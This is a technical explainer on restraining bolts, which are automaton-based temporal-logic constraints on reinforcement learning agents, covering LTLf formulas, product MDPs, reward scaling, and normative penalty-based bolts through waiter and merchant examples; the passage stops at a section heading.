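# Restraining bolts and other automaton-based constraints on reinforcement learning agents

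## Learning agents, temporal rules and automata

In reinforcement learning, a restraining bolt is a rule about sequences of events, such as "never serve the same guest twice", that an outside party attaches to a learning agent. Software translates the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, which tracks events in the agent's world and adds rewards or penalties to those the agent already earns from its task. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) took the name from *Star Wars*, where owners attach such a device to a droid to limit what it does. Other researchers use the same kind of automaton to block actions or to keep the number of violations under a limit. All of these methods build on an older theory that combines a model of a learning agent with a logic for rules about time.

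### The learning agent

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The usual model of its world is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function Tr that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each move from a state s to a state s′ by an action a. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent knows S and A at the start but has to discover Tr and R by acting.

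A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected sum of the rewards the agent collects, usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. An optimal policy has the highest possible value. In a discounted MDP, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state and always gives the same action for that state, so the agent needs no memory.

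Suppose a robot waiter serves one table from one bar. It has four possible states, given by where it is (bar or table) and what it holds (nothing or a drink). It can go to the bar, go to the table, pick up a drink or hand one over, and every action succeeds. Each delivery earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The best policy repeats four steps: pick up a drink, go to the table, hand over the drink and return to the bar. Rewards arrive at steps 3, 7, 11 and so on, so the value of starting at the bar with empty hands is 0.9² + 0.9⁶ + 0.9¹⁰ + …, or about 2.36.

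Q-learning is a standard algorithm for finding such a policy without a model of the world. The agent keeps a table of numbers Q(s, a), each an estimate of the discounted reward that follows if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. After every step, with reward r and new state s′, it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of each correction. Suppose every estimate starts at zero, α is 0.5 and the waiter happens to go round its loop. On the first round, only the estimate for the handover changes, rising from 0 to 0.5. On the second round, the walk to the table leads to a state whose best estimate is now 0.5, so the walk gets 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. On the third round, the pick-up gets about 0.10. Credit for the reward thus spreads backwards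 to the actions that led to it. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the true values.

### A rule that depends on the past

De Giacomo and colleagues give a richer version of the waiter example. Their robot serves drinks and snacks at a party and earns a reward for each delivery. Its state includes its own position and the locations of the items and the guests. The robot does not remember who received what and cannot tell one guest from another. Someone now wants to add the rule that the robot must serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and must not serve alcohol to minors.

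When the robot stands at a guest Anna's table with a drink in hand, giving it to her is right if she has had nothing from the robot that evening, but breaches the drink clause if it brought her a lemonade ten minutes ago. The state and action are the same in both cases, so a reward R(s, a, s′) must assign them the same number and therefore cannot express the clause.

A reward that depends on the history is called non-Markovian. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, give other everyday cases, such as closing a door whenever one has opened it, or bringing coffee only after a request. There are infinitely many histories, so a designer cannot list a reward for each and needs a compact language to specify which ones to reward.

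The alcohol clause poses a different problem. Whether the robot may serve a guest wine depends on the guest's age, not on past events. The robot has no access to the guest's age, and a better memory would not provide it.

### Writing the rule down

The languages in question describe traces. A fluent is a true-or-false fact about the world, such as "Anna is receiving a drink", and a trace is the finite sequence of fluent values that an episode produces, one set of values per step. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out the two logics in 2013. LTLf, the simpler one, takes the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→) and adds operators for time:

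| Formula | Name | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next | there is a next step and φ holds there |
| ●φ | weak next | φ holds at the next step, or there is no next step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step from now until just before it |
| ◇φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later step |
| □φ | always | φ holds now and at every later step |

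The "f" in LTLf stands for "finite". Computer scientists devised its parent logic, LTL, for programs that run forever, and some formulas change meaning when a trace has a last step. On an infinite trace, □◇φ means that φ keeps recurring forever, but De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it means only that φ holds at the last step. LTLf also has two versions of "next", because ○φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, which makes "not next φ" true there and "next not φ" false.

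Let d be the fluent "Anna is receiving a drink". De Giacomo and colleagues give the party rule in words only, but one way to write its drink clause for Anna is

◇d ∧ □(d → ●□¬d)

The formula means that at some step Anna gets a drink, and whenever she gets one, she gets none at any later step. It uses the weak next because with ○, an episode that ended at the step of her first drink would count as a breach, since no next step would exist. The alcohol clause is □(a → ¬m), where a means "this guest is receiving alcohol" and m means "this guest is a minor".

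LDLf, the second logic, adds regular expressions, the patterns used in text search. ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace, starting now, matches the pattern ρ and that φ holds where the stretch ends; [ρ]φ means that φ holds at the end of every matching stretch that starts now. LDLf can express every property that a finite automaton can track, including some that LTLf cannot, such as that a trace has an even number of steps. Brafman and colleagues use it for a robot that needs new permission before each entry into a restricted area. Checking whether some trace satisfies a formula is no harder in the worst case for LDLf than for LTLf.

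### From formula to automaton

For every formula in either logic there is a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. The automaton starts in a fixed state and reads the fluents step by step. Each reading sends it to one definite next state, and it accepts if it ends in one of its accepting states. The automaton for Anna's drink has three states:

- *None*, the starting state. It is not accepting. A step without a drink leaves the automaton here, and a drink moves it to *One*.
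- *One*, the only accepting state. A step without a drink leaves it here, and a drink moves it to *Too many*.
- *Too many*, which is not accepting and which the automaton never leaves.

Suppose Anna gets a drink at steps 2 and 4 of a five-step episode. The automaton is still in *None* after step 1, moves to *One* at step 2, stays there at step 3, moves to *Too many* at step 4, and stays there at step 5.

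*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) sorts the states of such automata under four verdicts, according to whether the trace so far satisfies or violates the rule and whether any continuation could change that. For the drink clause, *None* is a violation for now, *One* is satisfaction for now, and *Too many* is a permanent violation. Permanent satisfaction never occurs with this clause, because a second drink can always still arrive. The automaton detects a second drink at the step where it happens, but it can detect a missing drink only when the episode ends in *None*.

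Brafman and colleagues describe an algorithm that builds the automaton by tracking which obligations are still open. At the start, the open obligation is the whole clause. Once Anna has a drink, the remaining obligation is □¬d, no drink from here on. Another drink makes that permanently false. These three situations are the automaton's three states. In practice, software such as Spot's *ltlf2dfa* turns LTLf formulas into automata.

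The main weakness of this method is how large the automaton can become. The algorithm first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which can be in several states at once and may be exponentially larger than the formula. Making it deterministic can increase its size exponentially again, so in the worst case the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A quantity such as 2^(2ⁿ) is 256 for n = 3 and over four billion for n = 5. Brafman and colleagues add that the size is manageable in most cases. The three-state automaton for the drink clause is consistent with this, though it is only one small example.

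De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, found that writing the rule about the past avoids one of the two exponentials. "Anna is getting a drink now and has had one before" has this form. Converting an existing formula to this form takes a lot of computation, so the rule's author has to write it about the past from the start.

### The product MDP

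Brafman and colleagues turn formulas into rewards by pairing each formula φᵢ with a number rᵢ. At every step, the agent receives rᵢ for each φᵢ that the trace so far satisfies. With the drink clause as φ, the waiter therefore collects r at every step that the automaton spends in *One*, not just once for serving Anna. A designer who wants to judge only whole episodes can add a fluent that becomes true at the end and require it in the formula. Brafman and colleagues warn that the best behaviour under the two schemes may differ.

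Either way the reward depends on the history, but Q-learning is designed for rewards that do not. The product MDP solves this by putting the relevant part of the history into the state. Its states are all pairs (q, s), where q is a state of the automaton and s a state of the agent, with one q for each automaton if there are several. The actions stay the same. An action a leads from (q, s) to (q′, s′) with the original probability Tr(s, a, s′) if q′ is the state the automaton reaches from q on reading the fluents of that step, and with probability zero otherwise. The reward for the move is the sum of the rᵢ over all automata whose new state is accepting, plus any reward for the task itself. This reward is Markovian because it depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair.

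For the small waiter with one table, four robot states and three automaton states make 12 product states, and the Q-table grows from 16 entries to 48. The two evenings with Anna now put the robot in different states, (*None*, at the table with a drink) and (*One*, at the table with a drink). Each state has its own entries, so the robot can learn to hand over the drink in one and keep it in the other.

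The full party rule needs three automaton states per guest for drinks, three for snacks and two for alcohol, which gives up to 18 combinations for one guest and up to 324 for two, before multiplying by the robot's own states. Brafman and colleagues prove that no smaller automaton works if each separate one is already minimal and each formula keeps its own reward. Writing the whole rule as a single formula reduces the total for two guests to 4² + 1 = 17 states, because each guest has four situations in which the rule is unbroken and all breaches lead to one dead-end state. But the automaton stays in that state for the rest of the episode, so it cannot register a second breach.

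Brafman and colleagues justify this approach by proving that the product is equivalent to the original process, with the same transition probabilities and the same rewards along corresponding histories. Because the automaton is deterministic, each history of the original process corresponds to exactly one path through the product. The rewards agree at every step because the automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. To use a product policy in the original process, the agent runs the automaton on the history so far and takes the action the policy prescribes for the current process state and automaton state. If the product policy is optimal, so is the translated one, a result that Brafman and colleagues credit to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996).

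The 2018 paper states the transfer of optimal policies in this direction only. De Giacomo and colleagues' 2019 paper gives the converse, that every policy for the original process also has an equivalent in the product, with the same rewards. So no policy that uses the entire history does better than the best policy that uses only the current state and the state of the automaton.

A learning agent doesn't need anyone to build the product. *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) explains that the agent learns as if its world had the product's form. The automaton runs alongside the agent, its state becomes one more input to the Q-table, and the update rule stays the same. The restraining bolt theorem extends this to an agent that receives the automaton's state but never the fluents that determine it.

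### Pay, punish, forbid or count

The automaton only detects whether the agent has broken a rule, and methods differ in how they use that information. De Giacomo and colleagues reward the agent for traces that satisfy the rule. Normative restraining bolts instead penalise violations, as AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) explains. A shield removes actions that would break the rule before the agent can choose them. In a constrained MDP, each violation adds to a separate cost, and the agent maximises its task reward while keeping the expected total cost under a limit.

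This choice affects which formula the designer needs. The three states of Anna's automaton are enough to reward a good episode. To penalize every surplus drink, the designer needs a formula that is true at each step where one arrives, because the automaton above is in the same state after two drinks as after ten. A shield needs a forecast of which actions could lead to *Too many*. The equivalence theorem guarantees only that the best policy for the product is also the best policy for the rewards the designer wrote down. If those rewards are badly chosen, that policy may still bring Anna a second drink.

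## Paying the agent to comply: the original restraining bolt

Giuseppe De Giacomo, Luca Iocchi, Marco Favorito and Fabio Patrizi, all at Sapienza University of Rome, presented the restraining bolt in 2019 at a conference on automated planning. They took the name from the *Star Wars* website's entry *Restraining Bolt*, which describes a small cylinder that restricts a droid's actions and works with handheld "callers" that make a droid stop what it is doing and report to its master.

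The mathematical bolt is weaker than its namesake because it removes no actions and cannot stop the agent. It adds to the agent's reward while a rule holds, so it affects only an agent that is still learning. Attaching one to a robot that had finished training would change nothing until the robot trained again. The proposal is new in how little information the bolt and the agent need about each other.

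### Two descriptions of one world

De Giacomo and colleagues pose a problem with two independent parties. One builds a learning agent and chooses the features it perceives, such as a robot's position and what it is holding. The other, which they call the authority, wants to restrain the agent and states its rule in terms of different features, such as a guest's identity and age.

A feature is a function that assigns a value to each state of the world. When the world is in state w, the values of some features make up the agent's state s, and the values of others make up ℓ, the current values of the authority's fluents. A sequence of world states w₁, …, wₙ therefore produces a sequence s₁, …, sₙ for the agent and a sequence ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ for the authority. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the two groups of features do not overlap.

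Researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that describes the world in logic, would normally connect the two vocabularies with axioms. De Giacomo and colleagues call this connection "glue". At the party, one axiom might be that if the robot hands over a drink at the window table and Anna is sitting there, then Anna is receiving a drink. Other axioms would have to cover guests who change seats or share a table.

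The bolt needs no such axioms. When the robot acts, the world changes, and both sets of sensors register the change. The two descriptions stay correlated although nobody has written down how. The authors do assume that the correlation follows a fixed pattern: the current agent state, the current fluents and the action together determine the probabilities of the next agent state and the next fluents. In symbols, this is a function

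Tr : S × L × A → Prob(S × L)

where L is the set of all possible combinations of fluent values. The agent doesn't know this function, and neither does the bolt. The authors consider the assumption a mild one, because a designer can always add fluents to L until it holds.

### What a bolt consists of

A restraining bolt is a pair

RB = ⟨L, {(φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ)}⟩

With k fluents, L has 2ᵏ members. Each φᵢ is an LTLf or LDLf formula over the fluents, and rᵢ is its reward. The definition contains no model of the world or description of the agent.

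A bolt for the waiter and its single guest, Anna, could use three fluents: d ("Anna is receiving a drink"), a ("Anna is receiving alcohol") and m ("Anna is a minor"). L then has eight members. With rewards picked for illustration, the two specifications are

- (◇d ∧ □(d → ●□¬d), 5), for serving Anna exactly one drink, and
- (□(a → ¬m), 3), for never serving her alcohol if she is a minor.

As in the scheme of Brafman and colleagues, the agent receives a formula's reward at every step where the formula holds. To give a reward only at the end, the bolt uses a special fluent, *Done*, which becomes true when the world reaches a configuration that no action can change and that yields no further reward. Each new episode starts a new trace and resets the automata to their starting states.

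### One time step

Suppose the waiter can carry lemonade or wine, so that it has six possible states: two places, and three possibilities for what it holds. Anna is sixteen and has had nothing to drink. The drink automaton is in *None*. The alcohol automaton has two states, *Unbroken*, which is accepting, and *Broken*, which it never leaves, and it is currently in *Unbroken*. The robot stands at the table with a glass of wine and hands it over. The following then happens:

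1. The world changes, and Anna now has the wine.
2. The agent's sensors produce its new state, "at the table, holding nothing". The delivery earns the usual task reward of 1.
3. The bolt's own sensors produce the new fluent values. All three fluents are true.
4. The automata read those values. The drink automaton moves from *None* to *One*, and the alcohol automaton moves from *Unbroken* to *Broken*.
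5. The bolt adds up the rewards of all automata that are now in an accepting state. *One* is accepting and *Broken* is not, so the sum is 5.
6. The agent receives its new state, the bolt state (*One*, *Broken*) and a total reward of 1 + 5 = 6. It updates its estimates and chooses its next action.

In general, the reward for a move from (q, s) to (q′, s′) by action a is

R″(q, s, a, q′, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + Σ rᵢ, summed over every i for which qᵢ′ is accepting

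If the robot had brought lemonade, it would have earned 1 + 5 + 3 = 9. If it had waited, it would have earned only the 3 for the alcohol clause. At this step, serving wine to a minor earns twice the reward of waiting. But the alcohol automaton then stays in *Broken*, so the agent loses 3 at every remaining step. A learner that looks far enough ahead will come to prefer the lemonade.

Late rewards slow learning, as the waiter's first rounds with Q-learning showed. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore grant part of a reward early in their implementation, as the automaton progresses, but they omit the details for lack of space.

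### Why the agent receives the bolt state

Without the bolt state, the agent could not tell Anna's first drink from her second. The same action would earn different rewards for no reason the agent could observe, and at best it could learn one response for both situations.

Even a robot that remembered everything it had perceived might not know which guests have had a drink. With one guest and one table, it could count its own deliveries. But if two guests swap seats while the robot is at the bar, and it cannot tell people apart, knowing which seats it has served won't tell it who has had a drink. The bolt's sensors do identify the guests, so its automata still track who has been served correctly.

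The agent receives a code for the current state of the automata, but never the fluents, the formulas or the list of rewards. It has to learn by trial and error what each code is worth and how its actions change the automata's state. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* that a single extra variable, such as an integer, can hold the code, and that the same variable works for any bolt.

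The agent can still learn something about the fluents from the code. If a robot serves wine and ends up in (*One*, *Broken*), it has effectively learned that the guest was a minor, but too late to avoid serving them.

De Giacomo and colleagues think a designer may be able to skip the logic and invent suitable extra inputs by hand for very simple rules, but that this is virtually impossible otherwise. In the worst case, just numbering the automaton's states would take exponentially many true-or-false features.

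### Reducing the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning

The 2019 paper defines a solution as a policy that maximises the expected sum of task rewards and bolt rewards. In this initial formulation, the policy may use the full history of bolt states and agent states, but not the fluents. Two lemmas and a theorem reduce the search for such a policy to a problem that Q-learning can handle.

**Lemma 4** puts everything into one process whose states are pairs (s, ℓ). Its rewards still depend on history. To treat both kinds of reward alike, the authors also write the task reward as formulas, one for each possible move of the agent:

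◇(s ∧ a ∧ ○(*Last* ∧ s′))

*Last* is true only at the final step of the trace so far, so this formula is true exactly when the most recent move led from s to s′ by action a. The agent then receives the reward R(s, a, s′). An agent with many features has an enormous number of such formulas, but they matter only for the proof and disappear at the next stage. According to the lemma, learning with a restraining bolt reduces to learning in this process, provided the policy uses the fluents only through the automata.

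**Lemma 5** applies the product construction of Brafman and colleagues. The states become triples (q, s, ℓ), where q stands for the states of all the bolt's automata, and the reward no longer depends on history. The task reward needs no automata, because it depended only on the latest move to begin with. The lemma allows the agent to forget the past, so that its policy can have the form

Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S → A

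with one action for each combination of current bolt state and current agent state.

Theorem 6 removes the fluents from the state as well. The agent learns in a smaller MDP whose states are pairs (q, s) and whose probabilities are averaged over the fluents. According to the theorem, learning with a restraining bolt reduces to learning in this MDP, and an optimal policy for it is also optimal for the original problem.

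The waiter example with lemonade and wine shows how each stage changes the size of the problem. It has six agent states, eight combinations of fluents, and 3 × 2 = 6 bolt states.

| Result | States of the process | Largest number for the waiter | What the policy may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma 4 | (s, ℓ) | 48 | all bolt states and agent states so far |
| Lemma 5 | (q, s, ℓ) | 288 | the current bolt state and agent state |
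| Theorem 6 | (q, s) | 36 | the current bolt state and agent state |

The last row shows why the method is usable. The agent keeps a table for 36 states, runs standard Q-learning, and needs no entry for Anna's age. If the authority adds fluents without enlarging the automata, the agent's table doesn't grow.

The proof of the theorem relies on two situations with the same q and s having the same value, whatever the current fluents are. This requires the current fluents to contain no information about what happens next beyond that in q and s, which is not obvious for a fact such as a guest's age.

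Later restatements of the result do not settle this point, because they change the setting. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, repeat that an optimal policy for the product is optimal for the original process. But in their version, a labelling function derives the fluents from the agent's own state, so two situations with the same s always have the same fluents, and the step from Lemma 5 to Theorem 6 becomes trivial. The 2019 theorem is a stronger claim, since it covers facts that the agent's state does not determine.

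Even if the theorem holds, "optimal" means only the best among policies that rely on bolt states and agent states. A robot that could see its guests' ages might do better.

### The case for a loose connection

De Giacomo and colleagues treat the agent as a black box. The authority doesn't need to know which features the agent perceives or how it learns, only the order of magnitude of the agent's task rewards, so that it can scale its own. The agent isn't quite a black box, because its builder has to provide an input for the bolt state and let the bolt add to the reward, but these changes are small and are the same for every rule.

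This independence lets people recombine agents and bolts. For example, De Giacomo and colleagues attach one bolt for the video game Breakout to two agents with different abilities, and each learns its own way of following the rule. One agent can also learn under several bolts in turn, although it has to learn a new policy for each. De Giacomo and colleagues contrast this independence with the earlier work of Icarte and colleagues (2018), where the learning agent itself evaluates the temporal formula and therefore needs access to every fact in it.

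The agent can also be simpler. A cheap mobile robot doesn't need sensors and perception software that only the rule requires. In the party example, the authors suggest that the bolt could use a commercial face-recognition service to estimate ages and identify guests. The bolt can stop giving rewards after training, but its sensors and automata must keep running because the finished policy chooses actions based on the bolt's state as well as the agent's.

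In a follow-up, *Imitation Learning over Heterogeneous Agents with Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020) extend recombination to imitation learning. They record traces of an expert agent performing a task, derive a logical specification from them, and build it into a bolt. They then attach the bolt to a different agent, which learns to imitate the expert. The expert, the learner and the bolt may all represent states and actions differently, and nobody specifies how to translate between them. This is useful when the learner cannot copy the expert's movements because their bodies differ.

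When an agent trains in a simulator, a programmer still has to encode the link between the two sets of features. De Giacomo and colleagues train their agents this way and then run the learned policies in the real world. The agent and the bolt each have real sensors for the world and virtual ones for the simulator. They assume that the simulator reproduces every development that matters for the task and the rule. A programmer must therefore make the simulated Anna receive a drink when the simulated robot hands one over at her table, which puts the link between robot positions and guests in the simulator's code. The method saves the work of stating that link as a logical theory that someone could reason with, but only an agent that learned directly in the physical world could do without the link altogether.

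### Optimal for the sum of rewards

The abstract of the 2019 paper promises conformity "as much as possible", and its conclusions explain the limits of that promise. The method does not guarantee that the agent obeys the rule during training, a point on which the paper contrasts it with the constrained policy optimisation of Achiam and colleagues (2017). Unlike shields, it does not guarantee obedience after training either. The paper remarks that "You can't teach pigs to fly", since an authority is free to choose any fluents and any formulas and may demand something the agent cannot do for any reward, such as serving Anna when the bar has run out of drinks.

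De Giacomo and colleagues seem to contradict this in the same paper when they describe their software, writing that, in general, a policy computed with enough training "will satisfy the RB specifications". The paper's conclusions are the better guide, because Theorem 6 concerns the highest expected sum of rewards, and whether the agent achieves that sum by obeying depends on the numbers.

Suppose a bolt gives a single reward of r at the end of the evening if Anna has received exactly one drink. The robot has already served her and has time for four more deliveries, each with a reward of 1. Without discounting, it receives r if it stops and 4 if it continues. Theorem 6 applies whether r is 3 or 5, but the optimal policy brings Anna four surplus drinks when r = 3 and none when r = 5.

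Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, work through a similar conflict. Their agent is a merchant who passes a rock and a tree on the way to market. It earns 50 points for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each item it unloads at the market. A bolt forbids taking wood with the formula □(at tree → ¬extract) and pays r at every step at which the formula holds. If the merchant obeys, it gives up 50 points at step 4, when it would have extracted the wood, and 100 at step 10, when it would have unloaded it. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, Neufeld and colleagues calculate that obedience pays only if

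r > 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103

This calculation deducts a single payment of r for the breach, but under the original definition the deduction should be larger. Once the merchant has taken wood, "never extract wood" stays false for the rest of the trace, so it loses all the payments from steps 4 to 9. Dividing 103 by 1 + γ + … + γ⁵, which is about 4.69, lowers the threshold to about 22. On either reading, the optimal policy breaks the rule when r is below the threshold.

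Large rewards do not remove the problem when outcomes are uncertain, because the agent maximises expected total reward. Suppose the bolt gives a reward of 6 for a faultless evening. If the robot hurries, it can make one more delivery for a reward of 1, but it has a one-in-ten chance of serving somebody twice. The expected loss is 0.6 and the gain is 1, so the optimal policy is to hurry. With several formulas, the agent may also give up one reward to secure another, even if the authority regards both rules as binding.

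The bolt makes disobedience less rewarding, so whether the agent complies depends on how the bolt's rewards are scaled against those for its task. De Giacomo and colleagues say in a footnote that finding the right scaling factor is important but outside the scope of their paper. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan note in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) that, in practice, the designer selects the rewards by hand.

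### What model checking would require

An optimal policy isn't guaranteed to be obedient, so the authority may want to check the finished policy. One option is model checking, in which an algorithm determines whether every possible run of a formal model of a system satisfies a temporal formula. If the model includes chance, the algorithm can instead compute the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

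A formal check of a trained agent can use the policy, the formulas and their automata, which are already available, but it also needs a model of how the agent's actions affect the bolt's fluents. De Giacomo and colleagues state that anyone who wants such a check must first supply this model by linking the features in S to those in L. The model is in effect the transition function Tr over agent states and fluents, which Lemma 4 assumes exists but which nobody has to specify for learning.

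For the waiter, such a model would have to include the probability that Anna receives a drink when the robot hands one over at her table, and the probability that she is a minor. The checker would also have to put the fluents back into the state, which would increase the number of states from 36 to as many as 288. That is still small, but one of the paper's Breakout games has 24 bricks with a fluent for each, which gives up to 2²⁴, or almost 17 million, combinations, not counting the ball and the paddle.

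The result would hold only for the model. If the model assumed that the bolt's camera always estimates age correctly, a policy could pass the check and still serve wine to a sixteen-year-old whom the camera estimated to be twenty.

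## Punishing violations: normative restraining bolts

A norm, such as "never serve alcohol to minors", describes how an agent ought to behave, but the agent can break it. Neufeld and colleagues argue that a bolt that punishes violations suits social, legal and ethical norms better than one that rewards obedience. Their normative restraining bolt, proposed in 2024, gives no reward for obedience and subtracts a fixed number, the penalty weight, from the reward each time the agent violates a norm.

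Most of the norms they consider are conditional. In deontic logic, the logic of duties, O(α|β) means that α is obligatory when β holds. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, and permissions serve only as exceptions to other norms.

### How paying for compliance can backfire

A conditional norm counts as obeyed whenever its condition is not met. The alcohol clause □(a → ¬m) holds throughout an evening when nobody drinks alcohol, so its automaton stays in the accepting state and the original bolt gives the robot a reward at every step. The robot can therefore collect more reward by making the evening longer.

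Suppose the waiter has one lemonade left to deliver. Delivering it earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The bolt adds a reward of 3 per step for the alcohol clause, and γ is 0.9. Delivering at once is worth 10 + 3 = 13. Standing still for one step and then delivering is worth 3 + 0.9 × 13 = 14.7, and standing still for two steps is worth 16.23. If the episode has no time limit, the best policy is never to deliver, which is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. The waiter delivers at once only if the bolt's reward is less than about 1.11 per step.

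If the restraining bolt evaluates each step independently, giving a reward of r for every step without a violation is equivalent to giving a constant reward of r per step and subtracting r for each violation. When all episodes have the same length, the constant reward adds the same amount to every policy's return and has no effect. It does harm only when the agent can influence episode length, and using only penalties removes it.

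Neufeld and colleagues make this point with the merchant whom a bolt pays not to take wood. The merchant starts in an area where bandits attack. It can fight its way out, or try to escape, which always fails, and after fifteen failed attempts the episode ends with a loss of 50 points. A merchant that keeps trying to escape never reaches a tree, so it collects r fifteen times instead of the ten times it would on an honest journey. With γ = 0.9, the honest journey is worth more only if

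r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸ (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)) ≈ 60

This is below 103, the value they calculate r must exceed for the merchant to leave the wood alone, so no value of r works.

Under the original bolt's own definition, r has to exceed only about 22, but the upper limit of 60 doesn't account for another of the merchant's options. It can fail to escape a few times, then fight and walk to the market as usual. Each step of delay adds a reward of r and postpones everything else, which increases the merchant's return once r exceeds about 21.6. So practically no value of r makes the merchant both honest and prompt, although counting one more reward at the market would leave a small range that does. Neufeld and colleagues report that, in practice too, their agents got stuck in cycles to accumulate rewards.

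De Giacomo and colleagues can avoid this problem by using the fluent *Done* to hold back a reward until the end of the episode. The waiter would then get 13 for delivering at once and 0.9 × 13 = 11.7 for waiting a step. However, a late reward slows learning, and a single reward is the same after one violation as after ten, so an agent that has already broken the rule has no reason to obey it for the rest of the episode.

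### Formulas for violations

The alternative follows a proposal that Alan Ross Anderson made in 1958, to define "p is obligatory" as "failing to do p necessarily brings a sanction". In a normative restraining bolt, a formula describes the failure and the sanction is a number:

⟨L, {(ψ₁, −r₁), …, (ψₙ, −rₙ)}⟩

Each ψᵢ is a violation formula, and each rᵢ is a positive penalty weight. L is now a labelling function that derives the fluents from the agent's own state.

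The formulas describe violations because no formula can represent the duty itself, as Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove for LTL in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A formula for the duty would have to be true of exactly the traces that comply with it, and its negation would have to mean that the duty does not exist. No trace can violate a duty that does not exist, so every trace complies with the negation. A trace that complied with the duty would therefore make both the formula and its negation true.

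The violation formula depends on when the duty applies. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish three types, where α is what the agent must do or keep true, β is the trigger and δ is a deadline:

| Obligation | Violation formula | True if |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual (immediate) | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | at some step β holds and α does not |
| Maintenance | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | after the trigger, α fails before the deadline has passed |
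| Achievement | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | after the trigger, the deadline arrives before α has happened |

The alcohol clause is punctual. Whenever a guest receives alcohol, that guest must be an adult, so the violation formula is ◇(a ∧ m).

A maintenance obligation could require the waiter to stand still from the start of a toast (the trigger) until the host sits down. The waiter violates the norm if it moves before then.

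Suppose an achievement obligation requires the waiter to bring Anna's drink after she orders and before the kitchen closes. A violation occurs only when the kitchen closes and she still has no drink. If the party ends without her drink while the kitchen is open, the violation formula never becomes true and the waiter receives no penalty. A designer who wants the end of the party to count must include it in the deadline.

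Normative bolts can also refer to the agent's current action, which the original bolt's formulas could not. This is useful because many norms prohibit an act regardless of its result. In the 2022 paper, Neufeld and colleagues could refer only to states, so they had to describe cutting wood as moving from a place with a tree to a place with cut wood. If cut wood lay next to a tree, their formula would also have forbidden a merchant carrying wood from walking from the tree to the cut wood.

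A permission is a second formula with a positive reward that cancels the penalty. Suppose the host allows minors to drink wine if their parents are present, and let p be the fluent "this guest's parents are present". The bolt contains the pairs (◇(a ∧ m), −r) and (◇(a ∧ m ∧ p), r). If the waiter serves wine to Anna in front of her parents, both formulas become true at the same step and the net penalty is zero. The reward has to match the penalty in size, because a larger reward would give the waiter an incentive to use the permission.

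### Resetting the automaton after a violation

Every violation formula begins with ◇, "eventually", so once it is true it stays true, and its automaton cannot leave the final state it has entered. Suppose the penalty weight is 5 and the waiter serves wine to minors at steps 3 and 7 of a ten-step episode. Without any correction, it loses 5 at each of the eight steps from 3 to 10, or 40 in total (ignoring discounting). It would lose the same 40 if it stopped after the first offence, so the second adds no penalty.

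Neufeld and colleagues correct this by resetting the automaton as soon as the agent has incurred the penalty, so that the waiter loses 10 for two offences and 5 for one. The state to which the automaton returns depends on the type of obligation:

- For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its starting state.
- For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation.

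A maintenance obligation remains in force after a violation. If the waiter moves in the middle of the toast, it must still avoid moving again until the toast ends. The automaton therefore returns to its previous state, which records that a toast is under way, so the next movement counts as another violation. If it returned to the starting state instead, the waiter could move freely after one punishment, because the signal that started the toast has already passed.

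With an achievement obligation, returning to the previous state would cause the opposite error. That state records that Anna is still waiting for her drink, and because the kitchen is still closed, the automaton would register another missed deadline at every later step. Returning to the starting state limits the penalty to one per missed deadline. For punctual obligations the choice makes no difference, because the starting state is the only non-final state.

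The maintenance reset can cause the automaton to miss later violations. If the waiter is already moving at the step when the toast begins, the automaton goes straight from its starting state to the final state. The reset then returns it to the state just before the violation, which is the starting state, where it misses all further movement. A designer can prevent this by using a trigger that stays true throughout the toast, such as "a toast is in progress".

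The reset also means that the equivalence theorem of Brafman and colleagues no longer applies directly. The theorem covers rewards that depend on whether a formula is true of the trace so far, but with a reset, the penalty depends on new violations. Neufeld and colleagues (2025) therefore build the reset into the transition function of the product MDP and analyse that process without deriving it from one with history-dependent rewards.

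### Duties that arise from a violation

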